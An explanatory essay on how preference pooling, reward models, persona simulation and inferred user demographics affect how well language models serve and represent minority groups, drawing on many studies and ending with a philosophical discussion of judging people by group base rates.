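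Suppose answer C is a page of sympathy with no checklist. Sixty percent of people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brisk checklist | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, checklist with sympathy | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C, sympathy only | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60 percent of people prefer A to B. If the company drops C from the comparisons, A beats B by 60 to 40 and becomes the chatbot's answer, although nobody's preferences have changed. Which group gets its favorite answer therefore depends partly on which other answers the company included.

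B is a reasonable winner because everyone ranks it first or second, so pooling doesn't always sacrifice the minority. But the majority could get its way by lying. If the 60 percent claimed to prefer C to B, A would win with a score of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who compare answers have this incentive to lie whenever they want to influence the finished model.

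### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a chatbot trained on a single reward model must serve some groups worse than a chatbot trained for each of them alone would. The minimum shortfall grows as a group's preferences differ more from other groups' and as its share of the data shrinks.

They then trained reward models on choices from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy was 73 percent for the first group and 49 percent for the second. When it was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 and 42 percent, so the model did worse for the minority than random guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time. Most of the drop in accuracy for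 the minority had already occurred at two to one. This makes sense because a single score can't match the preferences of two groups that want opposite things, and a modest majority is enough to decide which group it matches.

GPT-4 played all the people in this experiment, following written descriptions of what each group liked. Real demographic groups overlap much more in what they want, so a real minority would probably lose less.

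Chakraborty and colleagues propose a training method that first sorts people by their choices, not their demographics. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. During the chatbot's training, it then keeps checking which group is worst off and improves the chatbot for that group. In symbols, it looks for the chatbot π that achieves

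max over π of (min over groups *u* of the average reward *r*ᵤ),

minus the usual penalty for departing from the original model.

In one test, an ordinary reward model was trained on data in which the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. The resulting chatbot beat the original model 55 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. With the new method, the figures were 57.5 and 60 percent. Each figure comes from only 50 instructions, so chance could easily shift it by 7 points, but the minority also did better with the new method in the other two tests.

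Always helping the worst-off group can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose one chatbot is worth 9 points to 99 percent of users and 4 points to the rest, while another is worth 5 points to everybody. A designer who follows this rule would choose the second. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) takes a middle course, in which each group has a minimum level of benefit that someone has to set. It proves that maximizing the average can leave some groups below their minimum even when the system could meet every group's minimum, and that weighting people's interests suitably can fix this.

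### Who gives the feedback

Most datasets of human preferences record little about the people who supplied them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, often controversial ones, and rated the answers from 1 to 100. All spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

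Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They randomly drew panels of 100 Americans, either from a representative sample or only from men, White people or people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how other people had rated that model. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that left people outside the group worse off. Panels of White people did at least as well as representative panels for the population overall, but their choices were worse for people who were not White, a problem that average satisfaction alone would not have revealed.

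No model suited most people. When the most popular one appeared beside three others, Americans rated it highest 45 percent of the time, while chance would give 25 percent. The rankings also differed by region. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama's fell seven places in Asia. These shifts may be partly noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

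Even participants who entered the same prompt disagreed about the answers. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled PRISM choices, which predicted new participants' choices only 64 percent of the time. A model with a fourteenth as many parameters did only about three percentage points worse, so model size is probably not the main obstacle. A model that gives each answer the same score for everyone can't predict both sides of a disagreement, and some choices are so close that people might reverse them the next day.

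### Whose preferences do finished reward models fit?

Researchers can also audit a reward model without knowing who trained it. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven openly available reward models score every possible answer to 493 Pew survey questions. She converted the scores into a share for each answer and compared these shares with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

The models differed a lot in how well they fitted people overall, but their rankings of which groups they fitted best were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The best-fitted groups included Southerners and people with little formal education. People with extreme political views and members of some religious groups were among the worst fitted.

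This seems to be the opposite of Ratto's finding that language models are less accurate about people with less education. The method may partly explain the difference. When a reward model scores all the options similarly, Yang's conversion gives them nearly equal shares, which fits groups with divided opinions better than groups that mostly agree. People with extreme views agree with one another on many political questions, so the results would represent them poorly even if the reward model had no leaning.

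*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examined how well language models' judgments matched those of different groups. For raw models, most of the gaps between groups came from differences in how many people from each group had rated an item. Correcting for this also shrank the gaps for models trained to follow instructions, but the racial gap remained in every model.

Some tests avoid the problem by looking for stereotypes directly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models and analyzed five leading reward models in depth. Those five gave higher scores to sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also to sentences that repeated stereotypes about gender and professions. The two tendencies nearly canceled out in an overall bias score. Across 24 models, those with better scores on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial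 stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). A company that picks its reward model from the top of the benchmark may therefore reduce racial bias but increase gender bias.

Telling a reward model whose preferences to apply does not reliably reduce its biases. Yang found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from them. Reward models for images are also biased. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the person in a picture predicted its score, and that optimizing an image generator for these scores changed which people it depicted.

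The user's identity can affect a score even when the answer stays the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a recent open reward model on identical answers to prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The scores were higher when the prompt indicated a White or male person. This bonus may do little damage in training, because a common training method compares only answers to the same prompt, so a bonus they all share cancels out. But for each demographic version of a prompt, the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for that version than to answers written for other versions. This difference does not cancel out, and it teaches the chatbot to tailor its answers to the demographic.

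### Reading an assistant's guess

Tailoring requires some representation of the user, and researchers can look for one inside the model. A language model turns each word it processes into a long list of numbers called activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined a version of Llama 2 whose lists contain 5,120 numbers at each layer. At the end of a conversation, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the activations at its last word.

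A linear probe is a simple formula that reads an attribute from these numbers. It multiplies each activation *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)).

Chen and colleagues found the weights using thousands of conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education level or income bracket. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on conversations the researchers had held back.

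A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Chen and colleagues also pushed the activations toward one attribute or another and checked whether the answers changed. When they asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed the activations toward low income, it said there were no direct flights.

They then built a dashboard that showed the guesses and let people change them. Nineteen volunteers, mostly students and researchers, used it to plan trips, outfits and exercise. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent), but this may be chance because there were only 8 men and 11 women. One volunteer who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got only eight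 days after he set his income to low. Three volunteers noticed that the answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male.

### When the clues contradict the user

The conversations used to train these probes were flawed because a language model playing a woman often signals her gender through stereotypes, such as an interest in fashion. A probe trained on its output may therefore learn to detect fashion rather than gender. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) avoided this by training their probes only on introductions in which users either stated a demographic fact or stated none. They then built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three small open models. After the introduction, the simulated user asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

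When users had not stated their race, stereotypes strongly affected the probes' classifications. In Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations that mentioned things like miso soup, compared with 7.4 percent of neutral ones. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. The models hardly ever revealed such a guess when the user asked directly. But when a user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture after a stereotypically Asian conversation, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

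Stating an identity helped, but the probes were still sometimes wrong. Gemma's probe assigned the stereotyped group 56 to 74 percent of the time, and the stated group only 24 to 39 percent, for White and non-binary users and for users whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations after users had stated their gender.

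In these three models, stereotypes overrode what users said about themselves more often in the activations than in the visible answers. Only Gemma's answers mentioned the stereotyped group consistently more often, and only for gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points depending on the combination. Every question after the introduction contained a stereotype, whereas real users who say they are men and then ask about clothing design will probably ask about other things too.

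Clues about a person can also come from their voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that accept spoken questions. The models could tailor answers to a gender given in writing, but made little use of the age and gender that listeners would hear in a voice.

### The same question under another name

A user's name is a simpler clue, because researchers can change it without changing anything else. ChatGPT can store a user's name and take it into account in later conversations. The OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) generated answers to real users' opening messages while varying the user's name. A language model then compared the answers across millions of chats, and human raters checked a sample of its judgments.

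The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or clarity by gender or race, but they did find stereotypes. One user had asked for five project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the share of answers about each field depended on the user's name. The difference disappeared when the request was for "some" ideas instead of five.

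Overall, fewer than 0.1 percent of answer pairs contained a harmful gender stereotype, after subtracting the pairs that reversed the stereotype by chance. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2 percent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Before the final stage of training, which rewards preferred answers, the models' biases were about 3 to 12 times larger. Training with reward models can reduce some stereotypes even if the reward models contain others.

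OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same private chats. Human raters agreed with the language model's judgments about gender much more than with those about race, so the racial results are less certain. The method also changes only the name, so if women and men write differently or ask about different things, it misses how the model responds to those differences.

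### Dialect

Experiments on dialect cover part of this gap. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a technique in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. They showed texts in African American English and standard American English to 12 versions of five language models and asked, without mentioning race, what the writer was like. Many of the texts had a counterpart with the same meaning in the other dialect. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

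When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The associations with the dialect were more negative than any psychologists had recorded among Americans since they began asking in 1933. In hypothetical decisions, the models tested also gave writers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, and more often convicted them of crimes and sentenced them to death.

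Larger models did not solve the problem, and training on human feedback widened the gap between what models said about African Americans and how they judged the group's dialect. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, in which the final training reduced bias. A possible explanation is that people comparing two answers can easily reject one that insults African Americans, but would have to see the same message in both dialects to notice that the model gave one writer a worse job.

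Naming the group can make the answers worse. Bui and colleagues (2025) found that models associated speakers of German dialects with traits such as being uneducated, especially when the prompt named the dialect. Developers have probably worked much harder to prevent insults to African Americans than to German dialect speakers.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* tests newer models on Straattaal, which mixes Dutch with words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. Seven models assigned 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to either a person whose name suggested a migration background or one whose name suggested none. A score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Forty Dutch people who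 did a shorter version averaged 0.84.

This association is partly accurate, because Straattaal developed among young people from migrant families. Knowing that is part of knowing Dutch, which may be why the models that were best at Straattaal tended to score highest. The models' ratings of social class are more worrying. On a 100-point scale, all except Qwen rated Straattaal at least 40 points lower than standard Dutch, while a separate group of 83 people rated it 36 points lower. An assistant that assumed a low income whenever someone wrote *doekoe* for money might leave out the direct flights.

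The study also raises doubts about calling such attitudes hidden. People sorted every word according to the stereotype in 100 of the 160 tests they completed, which suggests that they had noticed the pattern and applied it deliberately. A test can therefore measure open prejudice without naming it. It is unclear whether the distinction between automatic and deliberate associations applies to language models.

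### When is it useful to adapt to a group?

Pooling gives the 30 percent who wanted sympathy a bare checklist. One possible remedy is to tailor answers to a person's likely group. Eloundou and colleagues describe the argument that tailored answers may be more useful on average, and the objection that nobody can reliably infer a person's group from a name.

Even a correct guess about the group often doesn't help. Suppose half of users are young and half are old, and 80 percent of the young and 60 percent of the old prefer the brisk checklist. The checklist is still the best single choice for both groups, so tailoring by age satisfies no additional users. If the figures were 95 and 45 percent, giving the old the sympathetic version would raise overall satisfaction only from 70 to 75 percent. Tailoring by group helps when the groups' majorities disagree, but it always leaves out the minority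 within each group.

An uncertain guess about a user's group reduces the benefit further. If an assistant is 90 percent sure that a user is a woman, and 60 percent of women want to see dresses when they ask about party outfits, the chance that this user is a woman who wants dresses is 54 percent. One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting dresses. He objected to the wrong guess about his gender, but would have welcomed a stereotypical answer for a man. A woman in the study objected even though the chatbot had her gender right, because it failed to suggest hiking after she said she was a girl.

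Whether an answer should depend on who is asking also depends on the question. Restaurant tips and the tone of a reply can reasonably vary because people want different things, but whether there are direct flights to Hawaii does not depend on the traveler's income. The hardest cases lie in between, such as suggesting neighborhoods and colleges. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' suggestions to Black users matched where Black people actually live and study less closely than their suggestions to White users matched where White people do. By that standard, a better chatbot would copy existing patterns more closely, including those that segregation produced.

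Studies that score personalization by average accuracy can miss whether a system is predicting a person's own answers or just those typical of their group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven models people's demographic profiles and compared the models' answers with the people's own. The profiles raised average accuracy in five of the models, by up to 0.27, but only by moving the answers toward those of a typical group member. The paper recommends measuring how well the answers preserve each person's individuality. A system that learned from a user's own earlier choices could do well on both measures.

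Little is known about how a model's unstated guesses about people affect them over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalized chatbots, but it instructed the models not to speculate about users beyond the information they were given, so it could not measure the effect of such guesses. Neplenbroek and colleagues think users should know when a model infers their identity and be able to control how it uses the guess. Most of Chen and colleagues' volunteers liked having that control, though one pointed out that a person with little money might not enjoy having to set the dial to "low".

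## What makes the representation of groups more accurate?

The easiest ways to improve accuracy change only the prompt, so they need no new information about people. The others need real people to provide facts about themselves, answers to train the model on, or a standard for correcting its estimates.

### Changing the prompt

When Wang and colleagues replaced labels with names, typically Black names usually made a persona's answers more like those of Black participants, though not for Black men in Llama 2. Typically White names helped less. Names can't help with two of the groups that the models misportrayed most often, since no name indicates that somebody is blind or non-binary.

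*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine ways of describing a persona to five open models. Some prompts used a title and surname, such as Ms. Hernandez, and others used a label, such as "a Hispanic woman". The prompts presented these in a direct instruction, a description of a third person, or a short interview in which the persona had already answered questions about race and gender. Names and the interview format both reduced the number of words that set a group's self-descriptions apart, and made that number more equal across groups. On other measures of free text, the gaps between groups shrank consistently in only two of the models.

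The wording of the prompt also affected which language the models used. When told to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. When the prompt presented the same labels in an interview format, it always wrote in English.

The gain on survey questions was smaller. In OLMo-2-7B, the model whose answers were closest to real opinions, putting labels in interview form reduced the average earth mover's distance from 0.14 to 0.12 (random answers would score 0.25). With names, the distance stayed at 0.14 in every form, so a name seems to make a persona less of a caricature without making its opinions more accurate. Names can also suggest the wrong group. The surname Jeanbaptiste was chosen because it is associated with Black Americans, but one persona with that name became a history enthusiast from Paris.

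Two larger models did worse than random answers on the survey questions. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, assigned more than 99.9 percent of the probability to a single option in 88 percent of cases. An obvious response is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. A word with original probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. Setting *T* to 1.4 changes a 90–10 split between two words to about 83–17.

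Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4. At 1.4, its wording was as varied as people's, but only because it had started writing nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on the other three measures. A higher temperature makes every choice of word more random, including those where only one word makes sense. It also adds no information about which minority opinions exist in a group.

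Choosing a raw language model over the assistant built from it may help more. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a study in which raw models predicted human behavior better than assistants did. The gap grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. The life stories that Kang and colleagues used to bring simulated partisans closer to real ones also worked best with raw models.

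### More information about each person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. (Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, the company that sells digital twins.)

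In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each participant. The table shows how often it chose the same answer as the participant on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest political groups to predict.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Gap between political groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 7.9 points |
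| Interview | 69.4% | 6.9 points |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 5.2 points |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 5.2 points |

Always choosing the sample's most common answer would give 59.3 percent accuracy, so the demographic facts added almost nothing. The combined record closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic personas' accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. It also reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 points and the gap between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. The remaining gaps are no larger than the differences in how consistently participants in these groups answered, so there may be little left to fix.

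The results for race are less encouraging. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article on the original version of the study, Park explains that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so models make race-based generalizations less often. In the newer results, however, the interview alone doubled the accuracy gap between racial groups, from 1.8 to 3.6 points. The gap can double even if accuracy improves for every group, for example if it rises from 61 to 71 percent for one group and from 59 to 67 percent for another.

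The large overall gain seems to conflict with the results for Peng and colleagues' digital twins, whose accuracy hardly improved with 500 earlier answers. The results probably differ because Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new studies, whereas Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to standard survey questions from answers to other questions in the same survey and from an interview on related subjects. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

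Park and colleagues also found no benefit where the record contained less relevant evidence. In the games, which tested generosity and trust, the average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographic facts and 0.29 with the combined record. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

Relevance seems to matter more than length. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Using a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves gave 59.7 percent accuracy, no better than using demographic facts. The answers based on these paragraphs matched a demographic stereotype more often than they matched the person.

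Even with the combined record, the simulated population's answers varied too little and correlated too strongly across questions. Their standard deviation was 87 percent of the human figure, up from 70 percent with demographic facts. The average correlation between answers to two questions was 0.21, compared with 0.36 for the demographic personas and 0.12 for people.

### Training on real answers

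Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, further trained language models on how real groups had answered 3,229 Pew questions. The 22 groups included Southerners, Democrats and people without a high school diploma. For each group and question, the training penalty was

Σ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the share of the group that chose option *k* and *q*ₖ is the model's probability for it. Like the usual training penalty, this one is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real shares. Here, though, each set of shares belongs to a known group, whereas web text seldom identifies its writers' groups.

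On about 500 other Pew questions, training reduced the best prompted model's average earth mover's distance from 0.138 to 0.094. A second human sample would score 0.031, so training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the model and that sample. Training also helped on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

Training benefited the groups evenly, probably because each contributed the same number of examples. In the smallest model, it closed between 38 and 54 percent of the gap for each of the 22 groups. It also closed 44 percent of the gap for people aged 65 and over, although the training data contained no age groups. Suh and colleagues also checked that the model was responding to the group labels and not just moving closer to Americans in general. After training, its predictions for one level of education fitted people with similar schooling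 better than people with very different schooling, a pattern that was absent before training.

More data of the same kind would improve accuracy only slowly. A quarter of the training data produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that one model would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. They did not test combinations of identities, so the method may not help with groups such as Black Republicans.

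Training a model on a country's typical answers can make its average answers more accurate without improving how it represents differences between groups. da Silva and colleagues trained six models on answers typical of Germany or Mexico, following the existing CultureLLM method. Within Mexico, the Mexican training moved the models' average answers closer to the real average, raising agreement by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the Population Fidelity Score, which also measures differences between groups, fell by 0.010, and the median score for the size of those differences fell from 0.62 to 0.42.

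This makes sense because the training data contained typical answers for the country as a whole. A model can learn from them that Mexicans are happier than it had predicted, but not how happiness differs between Mexican students and pensioners. The natural alternative is to train on subgroups, but when da Silva and colleagues tried Suh and colleagues' method of doing this on one small model, the model still had trouble reproducing which groups differ.

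Few organizations have thousands of survey questions to train on, but many run a small pilot survey. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested whether a pilot of 74 people was enough to predict the answers of 1,392 others. All were South Koreans who had judged the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The researchers measured each person's discernment as their average rating of the true claims minus the average for the false ones.

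After training on the pilot, Qwen3-8B did badly when it wrote its answers as text and best when it had an added component for choosing among the options. The distance between the second version's predicted spread of discernment and the real one was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the best prompted method. Its predictions for individuals correlated with their real discernment at only 0.37, compared with 0.31 for asking a model about one claim at a time without any pilot data.

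The best version also failed to represent some groups well. Choi and colleagues measured whether traits such as education and faith in intuition were related to discernment in the model's predictions in the same way as in real people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.85 overall but only 0.40 for conservatives, though the figure for conservatives is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.65. A random pilot of 74 people would include only about 11 conservatives, which would give the model very little data about them.

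Another proposal is to train a separate model for each kind of person. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a "mixture of minds" that the company Semilattice built to simulate small merchants who take card payments. It groups people by how they write, much as MaxMin-RLHF groups them by what they choose, and then trains a separate add-on to the same language model for each of about 400 clusters. This might preserve differences that a single model would average away.

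The median cluster had an accuracy of 0.775, which Dahiya calls the state of the art because Peng and colleagues' twins scored 0.748 on the same measure. But the two tests used different people and questions, and Peng's twins had barely beaten a model with no information about the person. An AI system extracted Dahiya's test questions and answers from public text, so nobody asked the merchants anything. The weakest clusters weren't concentrated in any demographic group, but the company had discarded any clusters that failed to train. Dahiya acknowledges that accuracy for whole populations "is still to be shown".

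### Correcting the estimate with real people

Researchers can correct a model's estimate without improving the model, by measuring its error on a small sample of real people and subtracting it. Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of a city's residents support a new tram line. The city asks 200 randomly chosen residents, and 58 percent say they support it. The model had predicted 68 percent for those 200 people. It overstated their support by 10 points, so the city subtracts 10 from 70 and gets 60 percent.

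The general method is called prediction-powered inference. Let *h* be the average human answer in the subsample, *m* the model's average for the same people, and *M* its average for everyone else. The estimate is

*h* + λ(*M* − *m*).

With λ = 1, this gives 58 + (70 − 68) = 60. Researchers usually set λ according to how well the predictions track individual answers. If the predictions don't track the answers at all, λ is 0 and the estimate is the human average, 58.

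Choi and colleagues tested this correction with their 74 pilot respondents. People rated the false claims at 2.04 out of 4 on average. The correction changed one prompted model's prediction from 1.77 to 2.12, much closer to the real average, but moved another's from 2.02 to 2.11, which was further away. All four prompted methods ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that the corrected figures came mostly from the pilot's own average. The method also can't correct a model trained on the same pilot, because if the model has memorized those answers, it makes no errors on them for the researchers to measure.

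The correction saves few interviews unless the model predicts individuals well. If *r* is the correlation between predictions and real answers, *n* human respondents combined with predictions for many other people give about as much precision as *n*/(1 − *r*²) respondents without the model. At 0.37, the highest correlation in Choi and colleagues' study, 100 respondents would give about as much precision as 116.

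A correction for the whole population can also make a small group's estimate worse. Suppose 5 percent of the city's residents use wheelchairs, and 78 percent of them want the tram because it has level boarding. The model's estimate is 50 percent for them, which is 28 points too low, and its estimate for everyone else is 12 points too high. On average, the model's estimates are 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 28 = 10 points too high, as the city found. Subtracting those 10 points from the wheelchair users' estimate lowers it to 40 percent and increases its error from 28 points to 38.

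The city could calculate a separate correction for wheelchair users, but its subsample of 200 would include only about ten of them. If the model gives them all the same prediction, the corrected estimate is just the average of those ten people's answers, with a margin of error of about 26 points. With 100 wheelchair users, the margin would be about 8 points. A small group therefore needs nearly as many respondents as it would in an ordinary survey, and the city has to recruit them deliberately.

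### Checks before relying on a simulated subgroup

Some failures can be detected before running a survey. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose checking whether a model's answers are logically possible. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and simulated women rate it at 4, the simulated average for a population of men and women has to lie between 2 and 4. A stricter version requires the averages for all claims on a topic to be consistent with the same proportion of men and women.

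Even the easier version required the average to lie between the two groups for 80 percent of claims, and Neumann and colleagues found that only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed. The check is harsh when simulated men and women barely differ, because a tiny fluctuation can push the average outside the range. An organization should therefore also look at how far outside the range the average falls.

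The next check compares simulated differences between groups with differences that the organization has good reason to expect. For example, Neumann and colleagues expected men and women to agree about how harmful it is to claim that a circle is round, but to disagree about how harmful certain claims about abortion are. None of the nine models met both expectations. The expected differences should come from earlier surveys where possible, because otherwise a model may pass the check by reproducing the organization's stereotypes.

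A remedy can improve a model's results on one check and worsen them on another. Training a version of GPT-3.5 on 120 average human ratings made it meet every expectation about group differences, but its pass rate on the easier logical check fell from 44 to 19 percent.

The organization should also repeat its prompts whenever the model changes. In an earlier version of the paper, Neumann and colleagues (2025) compared successive updates of GPT-3.5. Between June and November 2023, simulated men's ratings of abortion claims shifted by 1.25 points on the six-point scale, while simulated women's ratings hardly changed. Anyone tracking the gap between men and women could have mistaken the effect of the software update for a large change in opinion.

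A model that passes these checks can still be wrong about a group, so the last check is a comparison with real members. The organization can ask roughly 100 members of the group some of the questions it plans to simulate, then compare the model's error with the error from using the overall human result as the estimate for the group. For the wheelchair users, the city's overall estimate of 60 percent is 18 points too low, while the model's prediction of 50 percent is 28 points too low. The city should therefore use the answers of the 100 real wheelchair users, and even its overall estimate would be more accurate than the simulation.

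## Can it be wrong to predict a person from their group?

Better data can correct a model that is wrong about wheelchair users. But some people object to a prediction about them even when the data are good, because they don't want anyone to judge them by their group. Philosophers disagree about whether this objection is sound, and many of them discuss it using an incident from the life of the American historian John Hope Franklin.

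### The coat check

In 1995, the night before he was due to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member. As he walked through the club with his guests, a White woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. He patiently told her that all the attendants wore uniforms, and that perhaps one of them could help her.

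Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, points out that statistics seemed to support the woman's assumption. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black. The share of a group that has some feature is called a base rate, and ignoring base rates is a classic mistake. In one of Gendler's examples, a pilot who identifies planes correctly 80 percent of the time reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked him, in an area where 85 percent of the fighters are Vietnamese. For every 100 fighters he meets, he will identify 29 as Cambodian, but only 12 of those will actually be Cambodian, so his report is more likely to be wrong than right.

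Gendler concludes that people who reject racism face a dilemma if they live in a society structured by race. They can avoid learning facts like the makeup of the club's staff, which is irrational, or they can learn these facts and then use mental effort to suppress the associations that come with them. Other philosophers have tried to escape the dilemma by showing either that the woman's belief was wrong in itself or that her evidence was weaker than it looks.

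### Can a belief wrong someone?

Suppose the woman had kept her coat check in her purse and had merely thought that Franklin was an attendant. According to Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, people can wrong others just by what they believe about them, which philosophers call doxastic wronging. Her main example is Spencer, a waiter who has read that Black diners tip less on average and expects the Black diner in his section to do the same. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

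1. Spencer's belief fits his evidence, and he bears the diner no ill will.
2. He still seems to wrong the diner.
3. Neither his actions nor the way he formed the belief can fully explain this wrong.
4. So he wrongs the diner by what he believes.

Basu supports the third step by imagining a security guard who thinks that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. He hates his employer, so he lets her go, just as he would have if he had thought her innocent. Basu thinks he has wronged Jada anyway. Basu also imagines a racist hermit who forms a demeaning belief about a man in a photograph and never meets him. She argues that the man's ignorance makes no difference, since someone who secretly cheats on a partner still wrongs the partner.

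The comparison with cheating shows that people can wrong someone who never finds out. But cheating is an action, so the comparison doesn't show that a thought alone can wrong someone. Basu also openly asks her readers to grant the second step, so the argument does little to persuade anyone who finds Spencer's belief unpleasant but innocent.

*How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) describes a further puzzle. Taking Franklin for an attendant would insult him, but that has no bearing on whether he is one, so it seems to be the wrong kind of reason for changing one's mind. And if the evidence already shows that he is a guest, nobody needs a moral reason as well. Marušić and White still think that beliefs can wrong people. Another common objection is that people can't choose their beliefs and so can't have duties about them. Basu replies that people have some control over their beliefs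 through how they respond to evidence, and that moral duties may not require voluntary control anyway.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* denies that a belief can itself wrong someone. Franklin might be wronged by a racist attitude that led to the belief, or by the act of expressing it, but not by the belief. *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* takes a position in between and places the wrong in the decision not to suspend judgment. This fits the security guard well, because he had no need to form an opinion about Jada's purse and could have left the matter open.

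### Do higher stakes call for more evidence?

Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. In its most common form, a belief that might wrong someone needs more evidence than a harmless one. This would remove Gendler's dilemma, because the woman's belief would be irrational as well as offensive.

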